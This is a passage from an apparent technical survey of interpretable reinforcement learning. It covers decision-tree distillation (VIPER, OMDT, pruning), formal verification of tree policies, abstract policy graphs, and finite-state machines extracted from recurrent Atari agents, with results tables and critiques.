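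This is also why VIPER should need fewer leaves. Where all actions do about equally well, the expert's choice is close to arbitrary, but plain DAgger still trains the tree to reproduce it, which adds leaves wherever the choice switches. VIPER rarely samples those states. But the weight is crude when there are more than two actions. If one action is disastrous and the others are equally good, the state gets a high weight even if the tree would only confuse the good ones with each other.

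Experts trained by policy gradients often provide action probabilities but no Q-function. In that case, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

### The guarantee

Bastani and colleagues start from an exact identity. Over an episode of T steps, the proxy's return falls short of the expert's by T times the average of V(s) − Q(s, proxy's action) over the states the proxy visits. Each term is the return lost by taking the proxy's action once and then following the expert. The terms sum to the total shortfall because each one starts from the state where the previous one ended.

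That loss is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with an upper bound, the sampling weight multiplied by a penalty for disagreeing with the expert. With J for expected total cost, which here is the return with its sign reversed, they prove that with high probability

J(proxy) ≤ J(expert) + Tε + a constant,

after a number of rounds that grows roughly with T². Here ε is the average weighted loss of the best available proxy on the collected states. DAgger's bound has uTε in the same place, where ε counts disagreements and u is the most that any single wrong action can cost. DAgger's bound thus charges every disagreement at the highest price, and the new bound charges each at the price of its own state. If the disagreements fall on critical states, ε itself can grow with T, and the total again grows with T².

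The theorem covers Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm for proxies with a convex loss. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so VIPER is a heuristic based on Q-DAgger and has no guarantee of its own.

### Pong, cart-pole and what the proofs covered

For the Atari game Pong, the expert was a deep Q-network that took the screen image as input, while the tree received the position and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score, where 21 is perfect.

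| Pong score | Leaves with VIPER | Leaves with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64 |
| 20 | 64 | 1,730 |
| 21 | 385 | 3,984 |

Gaining the last point made VIPER's tree six times as large. In cart-pole, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough to reach the maximum return of 200.

They verified different properties for different tasks. They had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove anything about winning. Instead, they computed how far the inputs could shift before the tree's action changed, for five random states. This took under 3 seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the same states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

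For a simplified Pong with known dynamics, VIPER produced a tree with 16 leaves that scored perfectly in 50 test games. But Z3, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution, found a way for the tree to lose. When the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the tree had a fault that the expert lacked, even though it matched the expert's measured return. Bastani and colleagues fixed the fault by adding one test at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

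For cart-pole, Z3 proved, using a linear approximation of the dynamics, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined how much such a short proof guarantees. They trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly maximal return. All three passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and two failed in actual episodes. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a state.

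Their verifier shows why trees are convenient to check. It cuts a box of possible starting states along the boundaries of the leaves, so that each piece has a single action, then moves every piece one step through the dynamics and repeats. The cuts are exact because the leaves are also boxes, but the dynamics step slightly enlarges each piece. The verifier can therefore prove that a policy is safe, but it may also report a safe policy as unsafe.

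König and colleagues also further trained trees that had learned from reward without an expert, using the failures as starting points. The average number of steps proven safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423.

### Smaller trees for the same return

VIPER's advantage over DAgger is less certain than the Pong table suggests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on the standard Atari version of Pong and found that trees of the same size did about equally well with either method. The study limited the number of leaves instead of the depth and allowed more flexible tests, either of which could explain why the results differ. Its Atari experts were also policy-gradient networks, for which VIPER's weights reflect how confident the network is in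 its action. That confidence may have little to do with how much reward a mistake would lose.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, asked how far VIPER's trees are from the best possible. Their method, OMDT, uses mixed-integer linear programming to search for the tree of a given size with the highest return. It works from the full table of transition probabilities and rewards instead of imitating an expert. They compared trees of at most eight leaves on 13 small tasks, with returns scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal policy scores 1. After two hours of search, OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the tasks. On an artificial task built from the exclusive-or function, it scored 1.00 against VIPER's 0.34. VIPER was well ahead only on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states, where it scored 0.80 against OMDT's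 0.43.

On a 12 by 12 frozen lake, where the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into holes, VIPER scored 0.19 and OMDT 0.68. The expert often crosses the right-hand side of the lake by a route too complex for a tree with eight leaves to reproduce. VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves on that region even though it never gets there, which leaves too few to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER's weights cannot correct this because Q assumes that the expert takes over after each action, so it can rate a route highly even if the route is bad for a simpler policy that cannot follow it to the end.

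Copying every action can make a tree larger than necessary. In another task, where a robot moves through a three-dimensional grid, a tree that reproduces the optimal policy exactly has 69 leaves, but OMDT found a tree with eight leaves that earns the same return.

OMDT is limited to small problems. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, report that it does not scale beyond trees of depth 3. Their tool starts from an optimal controller, which a model checker computes from a description of the system. It discards states where the choice of action hardly matters, fits a tree to the rest and prunes it, checking that the value from the initial state stays within a chosen ε of the optimum. In their example, a robot must reach a repair site on a slope without sliding into obstacles. The earlier version of the tool needed 17 leaves to represent the controller, while the new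 one needed 11 with no loss of value and three with a permitted loss of 0.001. The three leaves amount to "go up to the border, then right, then down".

With ε = 0.01, Kinská and colleagues obtained trees of at most eight leaves on 30 of 38 benchmarks, most of which have tens or hundreds of thousands of states. A single leaf was enough on 18 benchmarks, so the choice of action matters very little in many of these systems. The results are strong evidence that exact copies are often larger than necessary, but weaker evidence that hard control problems have small solutions.

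### Where one-variable tests work

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, from networks trained on ten control tasks. Seven of the tasks show the range of results.

| Task | Expert's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
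| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree kept nearly all of the expert's return on CartPole, but only 56% on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, two simulated robots. On LunarLander it beat the expert by a wide margin, so it was not a close copy. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the expert was overfitted.

One-variable tests suit tasks in which a few thresholds determine the action. In MountainCar, a car can climb out of a valley by always pushing in the direction it is already moving, which requires little more than testing the sign of its velocity. One-variable tests work poorly when the action depends on how variables compare with each other. A Pong paddle should move up when the ball is above it, so the boundary between "up" and "down" runs diagonally across the plane of ball height and paddle height.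 One-variable tests divide this plane into rectangles, which can only approximate the diagonal in steps. If both heights range from 0 to 1, n vertical strips with one cut each use 2n leaves and misclassify 1/(4n) of the area, so an error of 1% takes 50 leaves. A single test on the difference between the heights makes no error and needs only two leaves.

Kohler and colleagues found diagonal decision boundaries in a Pong expert, and added tests on the difference between two variables. With these tests, trees of 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, matched or beat the expert on six of eight Atari games. Trees with only one-variable tests fell well short at the sizes they tried. Bastani and colleagues' tree played Pong perfectly with one-variable tests, but it had 385 leaves.

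Robots add a further difficulty because a leaf can hold only one fixed combination of torques, so a tree controlling Walker2d's six motors has to approximate smooth movement with abrupt changes in torque. Kohler and colleagues matched their experts on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. Swimmer also has continuous torques, so continuous torques cannot be the whole explanation. Falling may matter as much, because episodes in Walker2d and Hopper end when the robot falls, and one bad torque can then forfeit the rest of the return.

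The results for HalfCheetah are hard to reconcile. Bastani and colleagues' tree scored 4,014 with 4,879 leaves, against their expert's 4,189, while Kohler and colleagues matched their expert with far fewer leaves. The experts differed in strength. Ringer and Tokic also describe training data generated by the expert and do not mention states from the tree's own runs. If they used only the expert's states, compounding errors could explain part of their gap.

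To prove stability on cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues put a linear function of the state in each leaf, which removes the jumps in the policy's actions. A leaf is then no longer strictly an abstract state, because the proxy again responds to differences between the ground states inside it.

### What pruning removed

Ringer and Tokic then prune their trees in three ways. One limits the depth, and another turns a node into a leaf when most of its training states share an action. Their own method, DACP, runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, and removes the least-visited nodes in batches. It measures the return after each removal and, if the return has dropped too far, restores the batch and tries smaller ones. All three methods also merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour.

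Checking the return is essential because a rarely visited node can be decisive, such as the one for the cell where an agent must jump the only gap in a long corridor. Ringer and Tokic report that DACP outperformed the other two methods in most tasks.

On CartPole, the last pruning step took the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. Most of the choices in the original tree therefore made no difference to the return. On LunarLanderContinuous, the return fell and then partly recovered as the tree shrank. The full tree of 1,024 leaves had 90% of the expert's return, a tree of 121 leaves had 52%, and one of 32 leaves had 78%. This pattern suggests noisy measurement, and the standard deviation at these sizes ran from about 90 to 160 points. An engineer who picks the best-scoring tree from such a sequence will tend to overestimate its performance and should test it again on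 new episodes.

### Trees for a team of drones

In multi-agent tasks, a tree policy must also account for the behaviour of other agents. Milani and colleagues extended VIPER to this setting and kept their trees readable by limiting them to depth 6, or at most 64 leaves. When a single agent used a tree and the rest kept their networks, its team achieved more than 75% of the expert's performance in all three test environments.

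Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, accepted much larger trees in return for closer agreement with the expert. Their experts are networks that steer drones across a 20 by 20 grid to capture three targets, exchanging messages on the way. With five drones, a tree of depth 15 has about 1,800 leaves per drone and chooses the network's action in 97.9% of held-out states. Depth 20 raises this to 98.3% but needs about 4,200 leaves. The choice of variables mattered more than the depth. With the raw observations as input, agreement at depth 15 was only 78.2%, and hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range, raised it to 97.9%.

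They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in systems with random behaviour. The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. For example, the computed chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The team missed the other two requirements because its computed chance of capturing all the targets in time was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and it did not divide up roles as clearly as required.

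These figures describe a simplified system. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal model two at a time, represent the others by statistics from recorded runs, and add up the collision risks of all pairs. They estimate that those statistics could introduce an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, and conclude that the total risk stays under the limit even in the worst case. But seven drones form 21 pairs, so by their own estimate the error could reach 1.68 points, which is more than the 1% limit.

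The formal result applies to a model of the trees, so the evidence that the networks are safe is also empirical. The trees and networks disagreed on 2.1% of steps, which over 200 steps gives a bound of 4.2 on the added probability of a collision. That bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and observed collisions in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% computed for the trees. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, 4.4 percentage points more than the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why the collision rates were closer than the capture rates.

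### Readable or only checkable

A person can follow any single decision in a depth-15 tree, because it takes at most 15 tests. But predicting a drone's behavior in general would require knowing about 1,800 boxes, and each of the five drones has its own set. Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and do not present them as something for people to read. For audits, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely.

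Other authors set much lower limits. Kinská and colleagues consider a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, or eight leaves, and Vos and Verwer chose the same limit. Kohler and colleagues consider deep VIPER trees unreadable because nobody could work through them by hand. None of these limits comes from a test of what people can predict, and Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree with familiar variables may be easier to follow than a smaller one without them. Still, a tree with 1,800 leaves exceeds any plausible limit. A person can read only one path or small subtree of it at a time, and only a machine can check the whole tree.

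Automated checking also has limits. Bastani and colleagues needed 36 to 40 seconds to test DAgger's 3,984-leaf Pong tree at a single state, compared with under 3 seconds for VIPER's tree. In König and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, 40 of 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory.

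## Graphs of abstract states built from an expert's behaviour

A decision tree gives an action for every ground state but doesn't show where that action leads. Predicting what a controller will do over the next twenty steps also requires the transitions between states. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) represents these transitions in an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is an abstract state labelled with the action the expert takes there, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one node to another under the expert's policy. The graph is a Markov chain rather than a Markov decision process because the expert's policy fixes the action at each node.

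### Building the graph

The method needs a deterministic expert, an estimate V(s) of the expert's return from each state, a record of transitions, and binary features that describe each ground state. The expert can take any input, since the method uses the binary features only to group states.

1. Discard recorded transitions in which the action is not the one the finished expert would take. This allows the use of old training data. Sort the rest into one set per action.
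2. In each set, calculate how much V depends on each feature.
3. Take the set and feature with the strongest dependence. If it exceeds a threshold ε, split the set into the states that have the feature and those that lack it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no dependence exceeds ε. Each remaining set is an abstract state.
5. For each abstract state, count what share of its transitions arrive in each other abstract state. These shares are the probabilities on the arrows. An extra node stands for the end of the episode.

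The measure in step 2 is the importance of feature f in set c,

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁)·√(p₀p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the set with f = 0 and f = 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of V in those two parts. The algorithm uses the size of I and ignores its sign.

Topin and Veloso test the method on PrereqWorld, a family of manufacturing tasks. In a small example with four items, the goal is to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 also requires item 4, while item 2 does not help reach the goal. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and every step that does not finish the task gives a reward of −1.

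| Useful items in hand | Expert's action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make item 4 | −3 |
| Item 4 | Make item 3 | −2 |
| Item 3 | Make item 4 | −1 |
| Items 3 and 4 | Make item 1 | 0 |

Each row covers two ground states, one with item 2 and one without. Suppose the record holds one transition from each of the eight states. Sorting by action puts the first and third rows together. In that set, the importance of having item 3 is (−3 − (−1))·√(½·½) = −1, while the importance of having item 2 is 0, because the average value is −2 either way. With ε below 1, the algorithm splits on item 3 but not on item 2. This produces a graph of four abstract states in a line, with probability 1 on every arrow, that predicts the expert perfectly.

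### Cost, size and prediction errors

The running time grows at most in proportion to |F|²·n, where |F| is the number of features and n is the number of recorded transitions. Calculating all the importances for a set takes one pass through its transitions, with |F| operations for each. Every split fixes one more feature, so a transition can go through at most |F| splits. With 15 features and 8,192 transitions, |F|²·n is about 1.8 million, which is trivial for a computer.

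The graphs also stayed small. As the number of items rose from 5 to 30, the number of ground states rose from 32 to about 1.07 billion, but the number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso infer that the size of a graph depends mostly on how many actions the task takes. However, PrereqWorld suits the method well because its states are already binary and large groups of them can be treated the same way. For continuous features such as a pole's angle or a car's speed, someone has to choose the cut-off points in advance, whereas decision-tree learning finds them from the data. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Milani, Topin and colleagues identify the reliance on binary features as an assumption that later work could relax.

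Two tests measured the graph's accuracy on tasks with 15 items. The first used the graph to identify which features matter in a given state. It was right over 93% of the time when the record covered 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when the record covered 80%. The second used the graph to predict the distribution of the expert's actions several steps ahead. Predictions were consistently correct in deterministic tasks. In tasks where ingredients sometimes survive, accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased.

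The experts in these tests came from value iteration, which solves small problems exactly, so V was exact. A deep network only estimates V, and its errors could cause needless splits or hide necessary ones.

### How the two approximations fail

Predicting several steps ahead assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, which can fail, as in the four-item task. Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest gap in return between the best action and the second best, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. The importance of item 3 is also exactly 1, so the published rule does not split the set. The graph then gives "make item 4" an even chance of leading to "make item 3" or "make item 1". For an expert that starts with no items, it predicts a 50% chance that the second action will be to make item 1, which is impossible without item 3. The corridor's misleading transition model had the same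 fault.

They justify the threshold by interpreting importance as the expected change in value when a feature flips. In the example that change is 2, not 1. The factor √(p₀p₁) is at most ½ and is much smaller for rare features. If only 1% of a set has the feature, the factor is about 0.1, and the difference in value must exceed 10 before the algorithm splits the set. The algorithm can therefore leave a rare but decisive situation in a large group, as DIBS can. It is unclear why the deterministic tests showed no such errors. Such cases may have been rare in the random tasks, or the code may have scaled the measure differently.

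A lower ε fixes the four-item graph but adds nodes. It doesn't fix the other approximation, that the expert treats states of similar value alike. Topin and Veloso would ideally group states from which the expert takes the same actions at all later steps, but checking this takes a lot of computation, so they use V as a stand-in. For example, a robot might leave a mail room by the only door and then turn left or right, depending on the address on its parcel. If both offices are ten steps away, the address doesn't affect V, and its importance inside the mail room is zero. The graph therefore merges the two cases for any positive ε and predicts a left turn with probability ½, even though the address determines which way the robot turns.

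The stopping rule also does not ensure that merged states have similar values, because it examines one feature at a time. Suppose V is 0 when two binary features agree and −10 when they differ, with all four combinations equally common. The average V is then −5 whether a given feature is on or off, so both features have zero importance and the rule does not split the set, even though its values differ by as much as 10.

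### Describing the expert and replacing it

These errors affect the arrows, which matter only for prediction. As in the corridor, a proxy that runs on the graph doesn't use the arrows. A graph that forecasts poorly can therefore still control well if its groups give the right actions, so a test of its control doesn't measure how accurate its forecasts are.

An Abstract Policy Graph has a different problem as a replacement for the expert. A ground state belongs to an abstract state if it matches on the features used for splitting and the expert takes the same action there. Placing a new ground state therefore requires querying the expert first, as it does with one abstract state per action. Without the expert, the graph is only a lookup table of recorded states. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as an attempt to memorise pairs of states and actions. CAPS builds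 its own graphs with a clustering tree that groups states by their variables and the expert's action and value. Over about 2,000 steps in five environments, its graphs agreed with the expert's actions at least as often as Topin and Veloso's in all but a grid world, where the expert was predictable enough for memorising to work without loss.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, tested a graph by using it to choose actions, rather than by measuring its action agreement with an expert. Their experts were deep Q-networks trained on cart-pole. They described each state by ten hand-written predicates, such as "pole falling left" or "cart near the middle", and recorded 2,000 runs of each expert. The resulting graph can be used to answer questions such as "What will you do in this state?" To test those answers,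 they built a proxy that acts on them at every step, taking the expert's most frequent action for the current combination of predicates. If the graph lacks that combination, the proxy uses a similar one.

In a high percentage of runs with the first version, the pole fell or the cart left the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the predicates could not express a situation the expert had learned to handle, in which the pole leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, and the proxy then worked. (The printed definitions count a pole as stuck only if its velocity is exactly zero, so the code presumably allowed some tolerance.) Running the graph exposed a mismatch with the expert that a human reader could not have detected by judging whether the graph's explanations sounded sensible.

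With twelve predicates, the proxies kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the experts. These averages cover 105 experts at different stages of training, many of them far from perfect. In individual runs from the same starting conditions, however, the two behaved quite differently. The rank correlation between expert and proxy was 0.55 for the movement of the pole and only 0.26 for how far the cart moved. The proxies also failed more often in the first 25 to 50 steps. When a coin toss at each step decided whether expert or proxy would act, the success rate fell to 72.95%, lower than for either alone. Climent and colleagues regard this result as evidence that the two strategies are compatible, since a mixture of expert and random actions succeeded in only 5.54% of runs. But the drop also suggests that the strategies interfere with each other a little.

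### Grouping by attention

In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) group states by attention maps, which give each state variable a number between 0 and 1 for how much the expert's decision depends on it. They argue against grouping by state value, because people have no intuition for it, and against grouping by action, because explaining an action by a group defined by that action is circular.

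The method uses a neural network to assign each ground state to an abstract state. Each abstract state has its own map, which blends the ground state with a baseline, the state in which episodes start. A variable with attention 1 keeps its value, and one with attention 0 takes the baseline's value. Training keeps the expert's action probabilities on the blended state close to those on the ground state. It also pushes attention towards zero and makes the assignment to abstract states more definite. For Mountain Car, the result includes an abstract state in which the expert accelerates left and velocity receives attention but position does not.

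This objective allows an abstract state to contain several different actions. If a map has attention 1 everywhere, blending changes nothing, so the expert's probabilities match perfectly however many actions the abstract state contains. Only the pressure towards low attention penalises such a map. Whether the groups can replace the expert therefore has to be tested, and Bekkemoen and Langseth did so by giving each abstract state its most probable action and using the groups to control the task. They ran the same test on groups that an ordinary clustering algorithm formed from other information, including the expert's state values and the activity in its last hidden layer.

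| Task | Abstract states | Expert's return | By attention | By network activity | By value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 9 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 | 14 |

Grouping by attention came close to the expert's return in most tasks. The two alternatives failed completely on Flappy Bird, where a flap at the wrong moment ends the episode. Part of the advantage may come from selection, because Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of abstract states for their own method after running it several times and inspecting the resulting groups.

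Grouping states by value did badly everywhere. A pole leaning left and a pole leaning right can have the same value but need opposite actions. This suggests that it matters a lot that Abstract Policy Graphs sort states by action before considering value, although the result doesn't test them directly.

In another test, the expert acted on the blended states and kept its return in all five tasks, including 492 on Flappy Bird. This is evidence that the attention maps describe what the expert uses. It does not show how well the abstract states can replace the expert, because the expert still chose every action. Even in the replacement test, the complexity remained in φ, which is a neural network.

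### Grouping by the expert's dynamics

A person describing a route through Four Rooms would probably name the rooms and doors, which none of these criteria is designed to find. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) look for them in the paths that the expert takes. They first calculate the most probable path between every pair of ground states under the expert's policy. A form of spectral clustering, which finds well-connected parts of a network, then sorts the states into groups called meta-states, whose members are connected by probable paths. The clustering also favours putting a state in a group if many of the paths out of that group run through it. Within each meta-state, they pick a few "strategic states" that lie on many of the exit paths and are far from each other.

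In Four Rooms, the meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors. The method ranked a door first if it led directly to the room with the goal. Larger games have too many states for this calculation, so the method covers only states within six or eight moves of the current one in those games.

Assigning one action to each of these groups would not produce a working proxy for the expert, because within a single room the expert moves up in some cells and right in others. A fixed action would soon leave the agent against a wall. The rooms could serve as the upper level of a controller if a second policy steered the agent to each door. Luss and colleagues suggest using strategic states as goals for training new policies. A Markov chain over the rooms would also predict timing poorly. If the expert always crosses a room in ten steps, the chain gives it a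 10% chance of leaving at each step, and therefore a 35% chance of still being there after ten.

Luss and colleagues accordingly report neither action agreement nor the return of a proxy. They use "faithfulness" to mean the stability of the explanation, though a stable explanation could still be wrong about the expert. When they varied the range of the calculation between three and six moves in a small version of Pac-Man, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifted by between 0.70 and 1.29 cells on average.

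Their main evidence is a user study with 32 valid responses. Participants saw explanations of two Pac-Man experts, one trained to eat the food and the other to hunt the ghost, and had to say which was which. They did significantly better with meta-states than with a visual version of VIPER's rules (p = 0.01), and marked fewer than 5% of the meta-state explanations as unclear, against more than 25% for VIPER. Recognising one of two known aims is much easier than predicting the next move. Dynamics seem to be a good basis for conveying an expert's goal but a poor one for reproducing its actions.

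### Training the expert to suit the graph

These methods all start with an already trained expert. *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) instead trains the expert itself on abstract states, then abstracts again by clustering those states so that each cluster corresponds to one action. It reports fidelity, apparently of actions, up to 26.63% higher than the best earlier method's, with competitive returns. In a user study, people's prediction accuracy improved by 35.7% on average.

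The observation that larger clusters go with higher fidelity motivated the method. This looks like the reverse of the usual trade-off, since merging two groups of a fixed expert's states can never improve the best achievable agreement on those states. Larger clusters probably go with higher fidelity because they are possible only where the expert behaves uniformly over a wide region. New states then tend to fall well inside a cluster, not near a boundary where a small error changes the action. An expert trained on abstract states has such regions by construction, because it must act identically throughout each abstract state.

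On this reading, *ATA* gains fidelity by changing the expert that the graph has to match. This is sensible for someone who has yet to train a controller and wants one that is easy to summarise. It does not help an engineer who has to reproduce a network already in use, because the graph would match a different expert.

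## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent Atari agents

The abstractions covered so far group ground states and assume that the current ground state contains everything the expert uses. A single frame of a video game often doesn't. For example, a still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) describes two remedies. The deep Q-network for Atari took the last four frames as input, while later recurrent networks read one frame at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones.

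A recurrent network stores its memory in a hidden state, a vector of real numbers that it updates with every new observation. Its action depends on this vector, so it may act differently on two identical frames. An engineer who replaces such an expert with a proxy over finitely many abstract states therefore has to group its hidden states as well as its observations.

Memories are harder to group because later actions also depend on them. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then waits. The waiting action is the same in all four cases, but the robot has to remember both the side and the slot until it grasps the object. After that, it needs to remember only the slot. One abstract state per action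 is therefore too few for this robot, although it is enough for a deterministic expert that reads the full state.

### Moore machines

A Moore machine has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and a finite set of observation symbols. Each memory state is labelled with an action, and a table gives the next memory state for each pair of memory state and symbol. At each step, the proxy looks up its next memory state and takes that state's action. The memory states are the proxy's abstract states, and each one stands for a group of histories.

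Suppose the corridor is dark, so that every cell looks the same. The expert then has to count its steps to walk three times, jump, and walk once more. A machine copied directly from its run has five memory states, one per step, but four are enough. The run ends after the fifth step, so the record contains no transition out of the fifth state, and that state can be merged with the first because both output "walk". The first three states also all output "walk", but they must stay separate because each is a different number of steps from the jump.

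A method published by Paull and Unger in 1959 finds such mergers in tables with gaps. Two states are compatible if they have the same action and every symbol recorded from both leads to compatible states, so a blank entry never prevents a merger. In the dark corridor, the fifth state is compatible with each of the first three, which are incompatible with each other. Li, Xu and colleagues show that this kind of conflict makes the smallest memory harder to compute. It also allows three equally small machines. All three cross the corridor perfectly, but in a longer corridor they would make their second jump at step 6, 7 or 8, depending on the merger.

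### Quantized bottleneck insertion

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract a Moore machine from a trained recurrent network in six steps.

1. Run the expert and record its hidden states and the features that its early layers compute from each frame. For Atari, they made 30% of the actions random after a certain point in each run, to get more varied data.
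2. Train two autoencoders, one to compress and reconstruct the hidden states and one to do the same for the features. Each unit of their codes can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the expert, so that features and memory have to pass through the codes.
4. If performance drops, train the combined network further to match the expert's action probabilities on the recorded runs. This was much more stable than training it on the chosen actions alone.
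5. Run the combined network and treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as a symbol. Enter every transition that occurs in a table.
6. Minimise the table with Paull and Unger's method, and merge symbols with identical transitions.

Step 2 uses the activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at zero, because an ordinary tanh unit is steep there and rarely settles at zero. Rounding to three values has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if there were no rounding.

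With 64 three-valued units, there are 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible memory codes, but no Atari network visited more than 2,621 of them.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they already knew the smallest possible machine. In one family of tasks, the environment moves through four modes, and the agent earns a reward if it picks the action for the current mode at every step. In the "Amnesia" version, each observation reveals the mode. In "Blind", the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed timetable. In "Tracker", only some observations are informative, and the agent has to count steps to know which ones. The smallest machines for these versions have 4, 10 and 10 states respectively, and the method recovered them exactly in 11 of 12 settings. In the remaining setting, a Tracker network with 98% accuracy produced a machine with 50 states.

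The same happened with the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. With the larger memory code, the method found the known machine for six of them. With the smaller code, it produced a 115-state machine with 96% accuracy for a grammar that needs only four states. Minimisation preserves every recorded transition, including mistaken ones, so a few errors can make a machine many times larger.

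### Six Atari games

The Atari experts had four convolutional layers and a memory of 32 numbers. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Expert's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
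| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The extracted machines matched or nearly matched the expert's score in four games, but in Breakout they earned only about half of it. A Breakout player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machines did not press it. This moment is rare in the recorded data, so the autoencoders reconstructed it badly. The autoencoders caused all of the loss, since minimising the machines left every score unchanged.

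The smallest Pong machine has 3 memory states and 10 observation symbols. Koul and colleagues used a version of Pong with three actions, and a Moore machine needs at least one state for each action it uses, so three states is the minimum. The current symbol alone determines the next state, and Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong policy needs no memory. This makes it another case of one abstract state per action, with nearly all the complexity in φ, here the convolutional layers and the feature encoder. The Bowling machine is the opposite case. It has only one observation symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays an opening sequence followed by a repeating loop. The Freeway machine always moves up.

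A memoryless policy with three actions should need only three symbols, one per action. The other seven probably remained because the table has blanks, so two symbols that lead to the same action still look different if they occurred in different states. If so, the finding that the current state makes no difference depends partly on combinations of state and symbol that never occurred.

### What minimising merges

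Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) returned to these machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* because they had found the minimal versions very hard to understand. They trained new experts on seven Atari games and three control tasks and compared the full machines with the minimal ones. A decision point is a state where the next state depends on the observation.

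| Task | Full machine: states (decision points) | Score | Minimal machine: states (decision points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 (0) | 21 | 3 (3) | 21 |
| Breakout | 2,479 (4) | 404 | 8 (8) | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 (34) | 3,060 | 9 (9) | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 (102) | 1,820 | 30 (30) | 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 12 (9) | −77.1 | 3 (3) | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 (249) | 204.9 | 19 (19) | 147 |

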